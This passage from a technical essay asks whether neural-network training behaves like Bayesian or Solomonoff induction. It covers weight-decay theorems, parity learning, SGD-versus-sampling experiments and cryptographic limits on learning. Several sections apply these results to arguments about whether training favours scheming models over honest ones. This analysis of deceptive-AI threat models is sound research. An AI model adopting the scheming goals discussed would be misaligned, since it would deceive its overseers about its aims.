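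The scale of the experiments supports his objection. The complexity of seven-input functions varies by little more than 100 bits, while switching between two ordinary programming languages can change program lengths by thousands of bits. No measurement at this scale could show that a network's prior follows program length in general, because "program length" could mean almost any ordering of these functions, depending on the language. The narrower claim that the prior falls exponentially with Lempel-Ziv complexity specifies the code in advance, and the experiments support it, at least for ReLU networks.

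Ebtekar and colleagues argue that frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Their claim is about trained systems, many of which can write out long computations, so findings about the prior over small networks with random weights neither establish nor refute it.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) avoid having to choose a universal machine by measuring complexity with the learner itself. They use how quickly a network learns a rule from data to estimate how many bits it needs to encode that rule. Their networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5, and the digit's color offered a simpler but less reliable clue than its shape. The networks relied on color when they had few examples and switched to shape when they had more, as the theory predicted from the estimated bits.

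These were trained networks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of initialization from that of gradient descent. Marty and colleagues point out that the number of bits also depends on what is built into the learning algorithm. To apply their method to scheming, one would have to measure how quickly a network learns each goal, rather than the length of the goal's definition in a programming language.

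## Weight decay and the length of the shortest program

Engineers usually train large networks with weight decay, which adds a preference of its own to the one that comes from initialization. Instead of minimizing the loss alone, training minimizes

loss on the data + λ × (sum of the squares of all the weights)

where the programmer chooses λ. Suppose two settings fit the data equally well, one with weights 3 and 4 and the other with weights 1 and 2. Their penalties are 25λ and 5λ, so training favors the second. In practice, the penalty shrinks each weight by a small fixed proportion at every step. At 0.01 percent per step, a weight that does nothing to lower the loss halves in about 7,000 steps.

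The penalty depends on the size of the weights, not on how much information they contain. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* that small weights can "smuggle" information in their later digits. For example, 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1 but takes more bits to write as a fraction (1117/50,000 rather than 1/10). With unlimited digits, a single weight between 0 and 1 could encode the text of a whole library while adding less than λ to the penalty.

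### A theorem for looped networks

Limiting the number of digits in each weight removes this problem. Musat (2026), in *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped transformers whose weights have constant precision, so every weight is a multiple of some step δ and stays below a fixed maximum. The networks can have any number of weights and loop any number of times, so they can run any program. With δ = 1 for simplicity, every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the sum of squares.

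Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes a function f, and let N(f) be the smallest sum of squared weights in any such network that computes f. Musat proves that

N(f) ≈ K(f) / log2 K(f)

where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. For other values of δ, the right side is multiplied by δ². If the shortest program is a million bits long, log2 K(f) is about 20, and the formula gives roughly 50,000 nonzero weights. Each weight replaces about 20 bits of program because its position carries information as well as its value.

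The first half of the proof turns a network with W nonzero weights into a program:

1. Delete every unit without incoming weights, since it always stays at zero. At most W units remain.
2. For each remaining unit, list the units that its nonzero weights come from. Naming one of them takes about log2 W bits.
3. Add the value of each weight. This takes only a few bits, because there are only a few possible values.
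4. Put a fixed program in front that rebuilds the network from the list and runs it.

The result is a program for f of about W log2 W bits, plus a constant number of bits per weight, so K(f) is at most that length. With 50,000 nonzero weights, the positions take about 780,000 bits, and the smaller terms have to account for the remaining 220,000 or so of the million bits.

The second half stores a program in a network:

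1. Take a square block of weights with b rows and b columns, and make exactly k of them nonzero. A block of 4 by 4 with two nonzero weights allows 120 patterns, enough to encode six bits. The signs of two weights could encode only two.
2. Number the patterns, and choose the one whose number matches the program's bits.
3. Add a small circuit that reads the block, with one pointer for the row and one for the column. It reads one entry on each pass through the layers and copies it into the context. This circuit needs about 11b weights.
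4. Add a fixed interpreter that decodes the pattern and runs the program.

A million-bit program is still far from the limit. Musat's choice of b and k gives a block with about 2,500 rows and 375,000 nonzero weights, plus 28,000 for the reading circuit. A block with 4,000 rows would reduce the total to about 161,000, still three times the number in the formula. A smaller δ widens the gap. If δ is 1/256, the 375,000 stored weights add less than 6 to the sum of squares, while the reading circuit, which uses many weights of size 1, adds more than 20,000. In this construction, the penalty on a million-bit program would therefore come almost entirely from the circuit that reads it.

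The theorem also doesn't account for running time. The network runs through its layers more than six million times before the stored program even starts, and these passes require no additional weights. Hubinger's argument about deception likewise depended on the fact that program length doesn't account for running time.

### What the best penalized fit achieves

Musat uses the theorem to compare weight decay with a Bayesian ideal. Give each function the total length

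−log2 P(data | f) + K(f)

The function with the smallest total is the most probable one, given the data, under a prior of 2^(−K). Musat proves that the function with the smallest penalized loss compresses the data about as well: the ratio of the two totals approaches 1. The programmer has to match λ to the task, because λ multiplies K / log2 K and must be about log2 of the smallest total length for the product to be about K. For a total of a million bits and δ = 1, λ is about 20. A rough estimate of the total is enough, since overestimating it tenfold raises λ only to about 23.

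The first half of the proof also implies that if a network fits all its training examples, its error rate on new examples from the same source is, with high probability, at most about W log2 W divided by the number of training examples, plus smaller terms. With 50,000 nonzero weights and 100 million training examples, the main term is 0.8 percent, however many zero weights the network has.

These results suggest why a large network with weight decay might avoid overfitting, but they are too coarse to rank goals. A ratio close to 1 still allows large differences in bits. If the minimum total length is a million bits and the best penalized fit is 1 percent above it, the fit is 10,000 bits longer, far more than the 15-bit difference in Hubinger's argument. The theorem also holds for every universal machine, because a constant number of bits makes no difference to the ratio in the limit, so it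 can't be used to determine which programming language a network's preferences follow.

Musat's results concern the best network across all sizes and weight settings. They don't cover whether training finds that network, and they apply only to architectures that can run any program.

### Random weights and small norms

Weight decay also has a Bayesian interpretation, because its penalty is, apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior over the weights. The theorem does not show that this prior amounts to the Solomonoff prior over functions. It is about the smallest network for each function, whereas a function's prior probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the networks that compute it. An earlier version of Musat's paper claimed that the two priors were equivalent, allowing for a polynomial factor, but the current version drops the claim and gives a partly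 negative result instead.

Suppose we draw each of d weights independently, with probability q of being nonzero, and let the networks grow without limit. The expected number of nonzero weights is μ = dq. There are two cases:

- If μ grows without limit, almost no networks have a small norm. When μ is a million, the chance of drawing fewer than half a million nonzero weights is at most 4 in a million.
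- If μ stays finite, almost no networks ever produce output. To write a symbol, a network needs some unit with both a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero weight leading to the output control. The same holds for halting. The chance that a network can do either is at most about 2μ²/d, or 2 in a million for μ = 1,000 and a trillion weights.

Ordinary random initialization belongs to the first case, since almost every weight is nonzero. Musat leaves open whether such a prior could still favor short programs. I see no reason to rule this out, because a network with a large norm can still compute a simple function if most of its weights don't affect the output.

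We could instead try to define a prior directly from the smallest norm by giving each function f the weight β^(−N(f)) for some number β, but these weights can't add up to one. About 2^K functions have complexity K, and each would get a weight of about β^(−K / log2 K). Once K exceeds β, the total weight of the functions with complexity K grows without limit as K increases.

### Circuit size in networks without loops

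For networks that run only once, the closest result relates a norm to circuit size. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studies ReLU networks with residual connections and compares them with circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Jacot doesn't use ordinary weight decay. The measure, R, roughly adds up the absolute size of each weight multiplied by how strongly that weight affects the output. (The proofs need a more complicated version.)

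One direction of the proof works by pruning the network. If we accept an error of ε in the output, we can delete all but about R²/ε² connections, however large the network was. For R = 100 and ε = 0.1, about a million connections would remain, and a circuit of similar size, up to logarithmic factors, can compute what the pruned network computes. The other direction combines increasingly accurate circuits for a function into one residual network with a limited R.

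The two bounds don't match, because translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates. Minimizing R therefore guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most the square of the smallest. If the smallest circuit has a million gates, the one found could have up to a trillion. This guarantee is much looser than Musat's result, but Jacot's networks are closer to ordinary ones.

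Jacot also considers whether these circuits can be found. No known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit does much better than brute-force search. But for functions that are hard enough to approximate, Jacot proves that the cost of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of their costs. This property, a loose form of convexity, often makes optimization easier. Jacot hopes to use it to prove that gradient descent finds an approximately smallest circuit, but has not yet done so.

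Unlike program length, circuit size increases with a schemer's extra reasoning, because that reasoning takes extra gates. Jacot's norm also rises when a function changes abruptly. It is infinite for a function that jumps from 0 to 1, even though that function needs only a tiny circuit. This fits Belrose and Pope's point that networks tend to avoid sharp changes in behavior. However, a guarantee that allows a circuit's size to be squared is too loose to show which of two similar models training would favor.

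### A penalty measured in bits

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) replaces weight decay with a penalty meant to match program length. The paper's standard is stricter than a ratio close to 1. As the limits on a transformer's size and running time rise, the shortest total description of the model and the data must come within a constant number of bits of the best that any program achieves, and the same constant must hold for all data.

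Shaw and colleagues prove that such penalties exist. In their construction, extra tokens in front of the input hold the program, one bit each, and the other weights act as an interpreter. A Gaussian prior, as in weight decay, adds more than one bit to the penalty for each program bit, so the penalty exceeds the program's length by an amount that grows with that length. This resembles the multiplying factor in Bushnaq's construction. Shaw and colleagues instead use a mixture of narrow Gaussians. With one centered on +1 and another on −1, each program bit adds exactly one bit to the penalty. Their method also learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single number. Weights that the program doesn't need can keep their prior distribution, which adds nothing to the penalty.

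Gradient descent can minimize this penalty, so Shaw and colleagues tested it on parity. They trained 42-layer transformers on strings of up to 20 digits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. For comparison, they initialized one network with weights compiled from a short program for parity.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Length of model in bits | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
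| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Loss plus description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| From the compiler | Loss plus description length | 870 | 100% |

All three networks were right on every training string. The solution that also worked on longer strings had a description about 3,000 times shorter, so the penalty strongly favored it. But training from random weights with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, didn't find it. Plain SGD did worse, producing a model of 2.4 million bits with accuracy no better than chance.

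Shaw and colleagues suggest one possible reason for the failure, based on a smaller experiment in which a two-layer network had to copy four binary digits. A hand-built solution described the model and data in 99 bits, but the best run from random weights needed 337. That run's mixture of bell curves had merged into a single peak, which removed the feature that makes short descriptions possible.

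Abudy and colleagues avoided the search problem by starting with small recurrent networks that exactly solved tasks such as predicting the next symbol in a string of matched parentheses. They then continued training these networks by gradient descent. On the parentheses task, the loss on test strings started 0.8 percent above the best possible value. Training raised this gap to 1.0 percent without a penalty, 4.4 percent with weight decay, and 5.0 percent with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. On the other two tasks, training with either penalty also did more harm than training without one.

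A penalty on description length generally kept the correct networks or found shorter ones that did nearly as well. But Abudy and colleagues had to search by random mutation and selection, because their measure of length gives gradient descent no slope to follow. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) plots the penalties around one correct network, and the surfaces are smooth for penalties on weight size but very irregular for description length.

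The drift away from correct solutions doesn't contradict Musat's theorem, which concerns coarse weights and very long programs. These networks had fine-grained weights and descriptions of a few hundred bits. The gradient experiments also used only one penalty strength, λ = 1, and a weaker penalty might have caused less drift.

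## What gradient training does that Bayesian updating does not

In the parity experiment by Shaw and colleagues, gradient descent from random weights missed a much shorter solution that the training objective favored. Exact Bayesian updating can't miss a hypothesis in this way, because it includes every hypothesis from the start. Whether this difference matters in practice depends on how often gradient descent reaches the solutions that Bayesian updating would weight most heavily.

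### One moving point

Bayesian updating on a network would keep a probability for every possible setting of the weights and update them all with each example. Gradient descent keeps only one setting, replaces it at each step, and stops when the allotted compute runs out.

Bayesian updating gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, because it multiplies probabilities, which can be done in any order. The result of gradient descent depends on the order of the examples and on the starting point. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current parameters, so a perfect fit elsewhere has no effect unless a downhill path leads there.

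Suppose a network has a single weight, drawn uniformly from the range 0 to 10. Values between 2 and 3 compute function A, values between 8 and 8.1 compute function B, and no other values fit the data. The posterior gives A a probability of 91 percent, because A has ten times the volume of B. But if the loss slopes down towards A from every point below 4 and towards B from every point above 4, gradient descent finds A in only 40 percent of runs. The function it finds depends on each function's *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which training reaches that function.

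In principle, noise can remove this difference. If we add random noise of the right size to every step and run the process for long enough, the settings it visits follow the Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes this method, called Langevin dynamics. In the example, the noise would sometimes carry the weight over the ridge at 4. In the long run, the weight would be at A for 91 percent of the time it spent at values that fit. With a high ridge, that could take far longer than any real training run.

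SGD is noisy too, because each batch is a random sample, but its noise has a different form. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives a case in which SGD settles on a line in the space of weights, while the posterior covers the whole space. By a standard measure, the two distributions are infinitely far apart. But many settings of the weights compute the same function, so two distributions can share no settings and still give every function the same probability. It is therefore more useful to compare the probabilities they give to functions.

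### How often training and random sampling agree

Valle Pérez made an early comparison of this kind on Boolean functions and found similar probabilities for the two methods. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, extended it to images and text. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers had to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones:

1. Train the network from new random weights until it first gets all 10,000 training images right.
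2. Record its answers on 100 other images. There are 2^100 possible sets of answers, about 10^30, and the experiment treats each set as a different function.
3. Repeat this a million times and count how often each function appears.

Randomly drawn weights would practically never fit 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues therefore estimated the Bayesian posterior by taking a million samples from the joint normal distribution that describes infinitely wide networks, conditioned on the training data.

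The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.70 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the Bayesian samples. A few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability under either method, and the probabilities that the two methods gave a function usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the Bayesian samples. Results were similar for other variants of gradient descent and for networks trained on pictures of clothing and on film reviews. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the prior is the main source of inductive bias and that the choice of optimizer has a smaller effect.

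SGD matched random sampling better than it matched a standard idealization of gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. About a third of the SGD runs produced functions that did not appear in samples from the idealized version.

The agreement is less surprising than it seems given the figure of 10^30 functions. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly the product of one hundred probabilities, one for each image. Two learners that are likely to misread the same few digits will therefore assign similar probabilities to whole functions. The agreement is good evidence that SGD and random sampling respond to the same features of easy images. It is weaker evidence that they would agree on the probabilities of two functions that give the same answers on ordinary inputs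 and differ only on rare ones, as a schemer and a helpful model would.

### The volume hypothesis

Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), replaced gradient descent with methods that don't use gradients. The simplest, guess-and-check, draws random weights until a network gets every training example right. With few training examples, its test accuracy was comparable to SGD's. This supports the *volume hypothesis*, which says that weights that generalize well take up most of the volume of all weights that fit the training data. If so, almost any method of finding a fit would generalize.

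Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and traced much of the agreement between SGD and guess-and-check to the starting weights. They trained 2,000 small image networks to tell 0 from 7, using 16 images, and found another 2,000 by guess-and-check. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on new images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8 percent. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3 percent, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

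This is because large weights produce large outputs, so once such a network gets every training image right, its loss is already close to zero, the gradients almost vanish, and SGD practically stops. With smaller weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary between the two classes away from the training images. Guess-and-check doesn't benefit from smaller weights, because rescaling a layer's weights in these ReLU networks doesn't change their yes-or-no answers. When Peleg and Hein ran SGD on networks that guess-and-check had found, it improved almost all of them, even though they already fit the data perfectly.

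They also found that wider networks improved SGD but made little difference to guess-and-check, so the benefit of width came from the training method. Even the narrowest network had settings that generalized well, since SGD found them when it had 400 training images, but with only a few images it found worse settings. Extra layers generally hurt guess-and-check and either hurt SGD or made no difference, so the harm from depth came from the architecture.

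Guess-and-check is possible only for tiny datasets. If the labels were coin flips, a random network would match 16 of them about once in 65,000 draws and 32 about once in four billion. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted a method for simulating molecules to estimate the volume of parameter space that gives each level of training and test performance. They used more data and found the opposite of Peleg and Hein. In many of their tests, the typical parameter setting with a low training loss did at least as well as a carefully trained network, although the advantage was smaller in wide networks.

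Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, and tested this with their volume estimates for networks with two-valued weights. The table gives the percentage of new images that their standard network classified correctly. "Random fit" is the most common accuracy among weight settings that make no training errors.

| Images of | Training images | Random fit | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
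|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

With 30, 300 and 600 training images, full-batch gradient descent led random fits by 27, 14 and 11 percentage points, averaged over three architectures and both kinds of image. SGD led by 23, 10 and 8.5 points. However, four of the twelve individual leads grew between 300 and 600 images. On the digits, the advantage of full-batch gradient descent also grew when measured as a ratio of errors. A random fit made 1.7 times as many errors with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600.

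Dataset size may well explain much of the conflict, as Pakman and colleagues say, but their results don't show the advantage disappearing. Larger tests would take a long time, since the longest of their estimates took 645 hours. They also note that networks with binary weights differ from ordinary ones.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that random fits can also generalize in ordinary ReLU networks with continuous weights, where a random fit is drawn uniformly from all the weight settings that fit the data. If a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, then a random fit of width W and depth D has an error rate of at most about wdWD/n after n examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights.

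The result holds in a weaker form when some labels are wrong. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is roughly that share times W, so at a width of 1,000 the bound is informative only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. Madhow and Wang prove that good generalization doesn't require gradient descent, but not that gradient descent and random sampling choose the same functions.

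### Learning a hidden parity

Gradient training and Bayesian updating differ most clearly on parity. Suppose each example is a string of n binary digits, labeled by whether a hidden subset of k digits contains an odd number of 1s (the XOR of the subset). A program for this rule needs only a list of the relevant digits and a few lines of code.

Linear algebra finds the subset quickly. Write s₁ = 1 if the first digit belongs to the subset and s₁ = 0 if it doesn't, and so on for the others. Each example then gives an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. With three digits, suppose the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0:

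1. The examples say that s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.
2. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1.
3. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. The subset is the first and third digits.

For n digits, slightly more than n random examples are usually enough, and the number of steps grows only as about n³. A Bayesian learner that knows the subset is small needs even fewer examples. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 digits out of 50. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets, so 20 examples usually leave only the right one.

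Gradient descent improves a guess in small steps, but when the target is a parity function, getting the guess partly right barely reduces the error. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a network that computes the parity of nine of the ten relevant digits is no more accurate than a coin flip.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested how much of an obstacle this is. They trained fifteen kinds of network on parities of 2 to 4 digits out of 10 to 30, with new examples at every step. With a well-chosen step size, each kind solved every problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. But the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, where n is the total number of digits and k is the number of relevant ones. If it grows as n^k, then going from 3 to 6 relevant digits out of 50 multiplies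 the training time by 125,000, while the program becomes only a few bits longer.

The networks found the answer gradually, not by luck. Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient is slightly different for the relevant digits, and that training slowly amplifies this difference while the loss stays almost flat. If training were a random search, some networks would have succeeded much earlier than usual, but none did in a million runs.

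Part of the difficulty comes from the problem rather than from gradient descent. If even a small share of the labels is wrong, the equations contradict one another and linear algebra can no longer solve them. Researchers believe that every algorithm then needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. Gradient descent is close to the best known methods in that case, and is far behind only when all the labels are correct.

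### Starting weights that imitate any learner

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proved a stronger limit when the hidden subset can have any size. The result applies to full-batch gradient descent with a tiny amount of random noise in each step. For large enough n, no network of polynomial size can predict parities noticeably better than chance in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, whatever its starting weights. Averaging the gradient over all examples cancels nearly all the information about the subset, and the noise hides the rest.

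If the theorem already applies at n = 1,000, full-batch gradient descent would need more than 2^100 steps to learn the parity of 1,000 digits. Bayesian updating on the same network would need far less data than that number suggests. The usual network for this parity has about a million weights that matter. If each takes 11 bits, the earlier argument about wide networks gives parity a prior probability of at least about 2^(−11,000,000). A learner that drew random weights until they fit the data would then generalize after some tens of millions of examples, though it would need impossibly many draws.

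The same paper contains a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Abbe and Sandon prove that for any learning problem some algorithm can solve with a polynomial number of examples and steps, there is a polynomial-size network, with specially chosen starting weights, that SGD trains to almost the same accuracy in a polynomial number of steps. The starting weights don't depend on the function to be learned. They set up a kind of computer inside the network, in which some weights serve as memory and each SGD step writes to it. Such a network can learn parities by simulating linear algebra. The proof uses SGD with one example per step, and the guarantee fails when the batches become large enough.

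This theorem requires a programmer to build the learning algorithm into the starting weights, and SGD only runs it, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training is a universal learner. It does mean that any proof that SGD can't learn an efficiently learnable problem has to assume something about the starting weights, the batch size or the noise.

For ordinary random weights, Abbe and Sandon argue from symmetry. A random initialization treats all digits alike, so if training fails on a typical random subset, it also fails on any particular subset of the same size. They also conjecture that, for very large problems, neither gradient descent nor SGD will learn a target function in a polynomial number of steps if the target has almost no correlation, on average, with the functions that random networks compute. If the conjecture is right, gradient descent needs functions drawn from the network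 prior to resemble the target at least slightly, whereas Bayesian updating needs the prior to give some weight to the target itself.

A language model trained on a large amount of text no longer has random weights. Further training starts from whatever methods of learning the model has acquired, so the limits on training from random weights may not apply.

### Is local learning a different algorithm?

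Bushnaq claimed in a talk, with deliberate exaggeration, that deep learning is a low-compute approximation of Solomonoff induction. Kaarel and Dmitry Vaintrob objected in a discussion that the three published as *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* Kaarel argued that updating a network prior by Bayes' rule and training the network with SGD are basically different learning algorithms, because SGD works by small local changes, which can struggle to find even a simple solution. Kaarel's examples were the wheel, a simple idea that evolution, which also works this way, has struggled to invent, and the XOR of a hidden subset of bits.

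Vaintrob added that a network tends towards the most efficient solution it can reach by modifying what it has already learned, rather than the most efficient solution overall, so every learned algorithm needs a plausible path from a typical starting point. He thought the solution Bayes' rule would favor is not learnable in any interesting real case.

Bushnaq agreed that what networks learn depends in large part on what SGD can find, and called his slides a simplified first picture. But he didn't accept that local steps always add up to a local search. Someone designing a car may first work on an easier problem, such as getting the wheels to turn without an engine, and then return to the original problem from a better starting point. A learner can also acquire rules, including formal logic, for choosing what to work on next. Its path over a long period may then look nothing like small adjustments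 to a first guess.

His reply is plausible for a system that reasons at length. Vaintrob acknowledged that a network with some grasp of language and logic could solve parity efficiently, though less directly. Such reasoning would make the system better at finding simple rules, but SGD still wouldn't select the system's weights as Bayes' rule would.

Kaarel also questioned whether Bayesian networks generalize well, and suspected that very wide ones generalize poorly on Boolean functions. Bushnaq proposed comparing Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian network and an SGD-trained network on the same problem, but noted that nobody can run the first two on most realistic problems.

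### Stopping before the simplest fit

Arguments that training selects "the simplest fit" apply only if training continues until the model fits the data. Developers of large language models usually stop when the budget runs out, with the loss still above zero, and show the model much of its data only once. The result then depends on which patterns the model learns early.

The parity experiments show how much it can matter when training stops. They used new examples at every step, so there was no fixed training set to memorize. For one idealized network, Barak and colleagues proved that on large problems the error stays at 49 percent or more for nearly all the time before the solution appears. If training stops during that period, the network does little better than guessing, even though a very short program fits every example it has seen.

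On natural data, networks usually learn simple statistical patterns first. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* found that they begin with averages and pairwise correlations and learn more complicated dependencies later, and reported signs of the same order in language models. In this simplicity bias, a pattern is simple if it involves few parts of the input at a time. Networks learn parity late, even though a short program can compute it, because no smaller group of its digits gives any information about the label.

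A network trained repeatedly on the same examples can get them all right long before it learns the rule behind them and does well on new ones. This delay is called *grokking*. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) compares it to cooling a liquid so quickly that it becomes glass instead of a crystal. In these networks, weight settings that generalize take up more volume than settings that don't, but gradient descent gets stuck among the settings that don't. An experimental optimizer that explores more widely removed the delay and found solutions that generalized despite large weights. Here random sampling would do better than ordinary training, whereas in Peleg and Hein's experiments it did worse.

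The simplicity argument for scheming compares finished models by the description length of their goals. Suppose a model trained to collect gold coins already earns full reward. Changing its goal to maximizing hydrogen, Carlsmith's example, might shorten the goal's description, but if the model's behavior in training stayed the same, the reward would provide no gradient towards the change. Only weight decay or noise could then cause it. For the same reason, if training had produced a schemer early on, the reward would not push it towards an honest goal that led to the same behavior.

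## Short programs that no efficient learner can find

Parity is hard to learn by gradient descent from random weights but not by every method, since linear algebra finds the hidden digits quickly. Cryptography provides rules that a short program or a network of modest size can compute, but that probably no method can learn from examples in a feasible amount of time.

| Rule | Short program | Modest network | Feasible to learn from examples |
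|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the fourth digit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parity of a hidden subset of digits | Yes | Yes | Yes, by linear algebra |
| A secure cipher with a secret key | Yes | Yes | No |
| A patternless function of 60 digits | No | No | No |

### Pseudorandomness

A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. More precisely, suppose the seed has k bits, and let A be any algorithm that outputs 0 or 1 and whose running time grows no faster than some power of k. A has some probability of outputting 1 on the generator's string, and some probability of outputting 1 on a truly random string of the same length. The generator is secure if, for every such A, the difference between these two probabilities shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every number c as k grows.

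Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that no fast test can tell a generator's strings from coin flips exactly when no fast algorithm that has seen the beginning of a string can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. Suppose some fast test could tell them apart. If we replaced the bits of a string with coin flips one at a time, the replacement at some position would change how often the test outputs 1. The test therefore gives a slight clue to the bit at that position.

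Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali extended the idea in the 1980s to *pseudorandom functions*. These are families of quickly computable functions, one for each secret key. An observer without the key may choose inputs and see the outputs, but can't tell the function from one whose outputs are all independent coin flips. They built such functions from any generator that doubles the length of its seed:

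1. Start with the key as the seed.
2. For each digit of the input, run the generator on the current seed. Keep the first half of the result if the digit is 0 and the second half if it is 1. This half is the new seed.
3. After the last digit, output the first bit of the seed.

With 128-digit inputs, the function has 2^128 outputs, but computing any one of them takes only 128 runs of the generator.

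### A stream from a 128-bit key

A standard cipher such as AES, with a secret key of 128 random bits, can be used to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each encrypted number gives 128 bits, and together they form a stream of any length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the machine-learning library JAX produces its random numbers this way, with the random seed as the key.

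Suppose the code for the cipher and the counting loop takes 5,000 bits. Adding the 128-bit key makes the program for the stream 5,128 bits long. The total-loss guarantee limits the Solomonoff mixture's loss to about 5,128 bits, plus a constant, however long the stream is. A Bayesian learner that already knows the cipher and gives every key equal weight loses at most 128 bits. Each bit of the stream rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so after 150 bits the chance that any wrong key still fits is about one in four million.

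A feasible learner loses nearly one bit on every bit of the stream:

1. The probabilities that a predictor gives to all strings of n bits add up to one. At most 2^(n−20) of these strings can therefore have a probability of 2^(−(n−20)) or more.
2. On truly random strings, the predictor's total loss is therefore n − 20 bits or less at most once in about a million times.
3. If a feasible learner did this well on cipher streams noticeably more often, we could use its total loss as a test to tell the streams from coin flips.
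4. No feasible test can do this if the cipher is secure.

On a million-bit stream, the learner's total loss will almost always exceed 999,980 bits. Trying every key would work in principle, but it would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion keys per second. The formal definitions let the key length grow, because searching all keys of any fixed length takes a fixed amount of time, even if that time is enormous.

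A network's architecture doesn't prevent it from computing the stream. A circuit for AES needs only tens of thousands of logic gates, so a network far smaller than current language models could compute any bit of the stream from its position, with the key stored in its weights. The network prior doesn't prevent a Bayesian learner from predicting the stream either. Suppose it takes ten million bits to specify the weights that matter. By Bushnaq's bound, a Bayesian learner with this network would have a total loss of at most about ten million bits, which is 1 percent of a billion-bit stream.

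The key is hard to find because, with a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit gives a stream that matches the true one in only about half its bits, so gradient descent has no useful slope to follow. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) gives a similar example, using messages paired with their encrypted forms. A model that contains the key can compute the probability of any pair, but learning to do so from samples would break the cipher.

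### Learning small circuits

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used cryptography to prove general limits on learning. They used a standard called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Valiant had proposed in 1984. A PAC learner sees examples labeled by an unknown rule from a known class. With high probability, it must find a rule that makes few errors on new examples from the same source.

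Their argument uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it:

1. Encrypt many random bits with the public key. Each encrypted bit, labeled with the original bit, is a training example.
2. The rule that connects them is decryption, which a small circuit containing the private key can compute.
3. A learner that predicted the labels of new examples better than chance would be reading encrypted messages without the private key.

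Kearns and Valiant proved that no efficient algorithm can learn Boolean formulas, finite-state machines or constant-depth threshold circuits, assuming that problems such as factoring large numbers are hard. This holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, so using a larger network than necessary doesn't avoid the limit. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes constant-depth threshold circuits as a discrete analogue of neural networks. These circuits, known as TC⁰, also bound what a transformer can compute in one pass. So even shallow networks can compute rules that no efficient algorithm can learn.

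Goldberg and colleagues also prove a version for pseudorandom functions. Suppose an efficient learner could predict typical small circuits slightly better than chance. Someone facing an unknown function, either pseudorandom or truly random, could then identify it:

1. Ask for its outputs on random inputs and give these examples to the learner.
2. Have the learner predict the output on a new input, and check the answer.
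3. If the function is pseudorandom, a small circuit computes it, so the learner is right more than half the time.
4. If the function is truly random, the examples contain no information about the new output, so the learner is right half the time.

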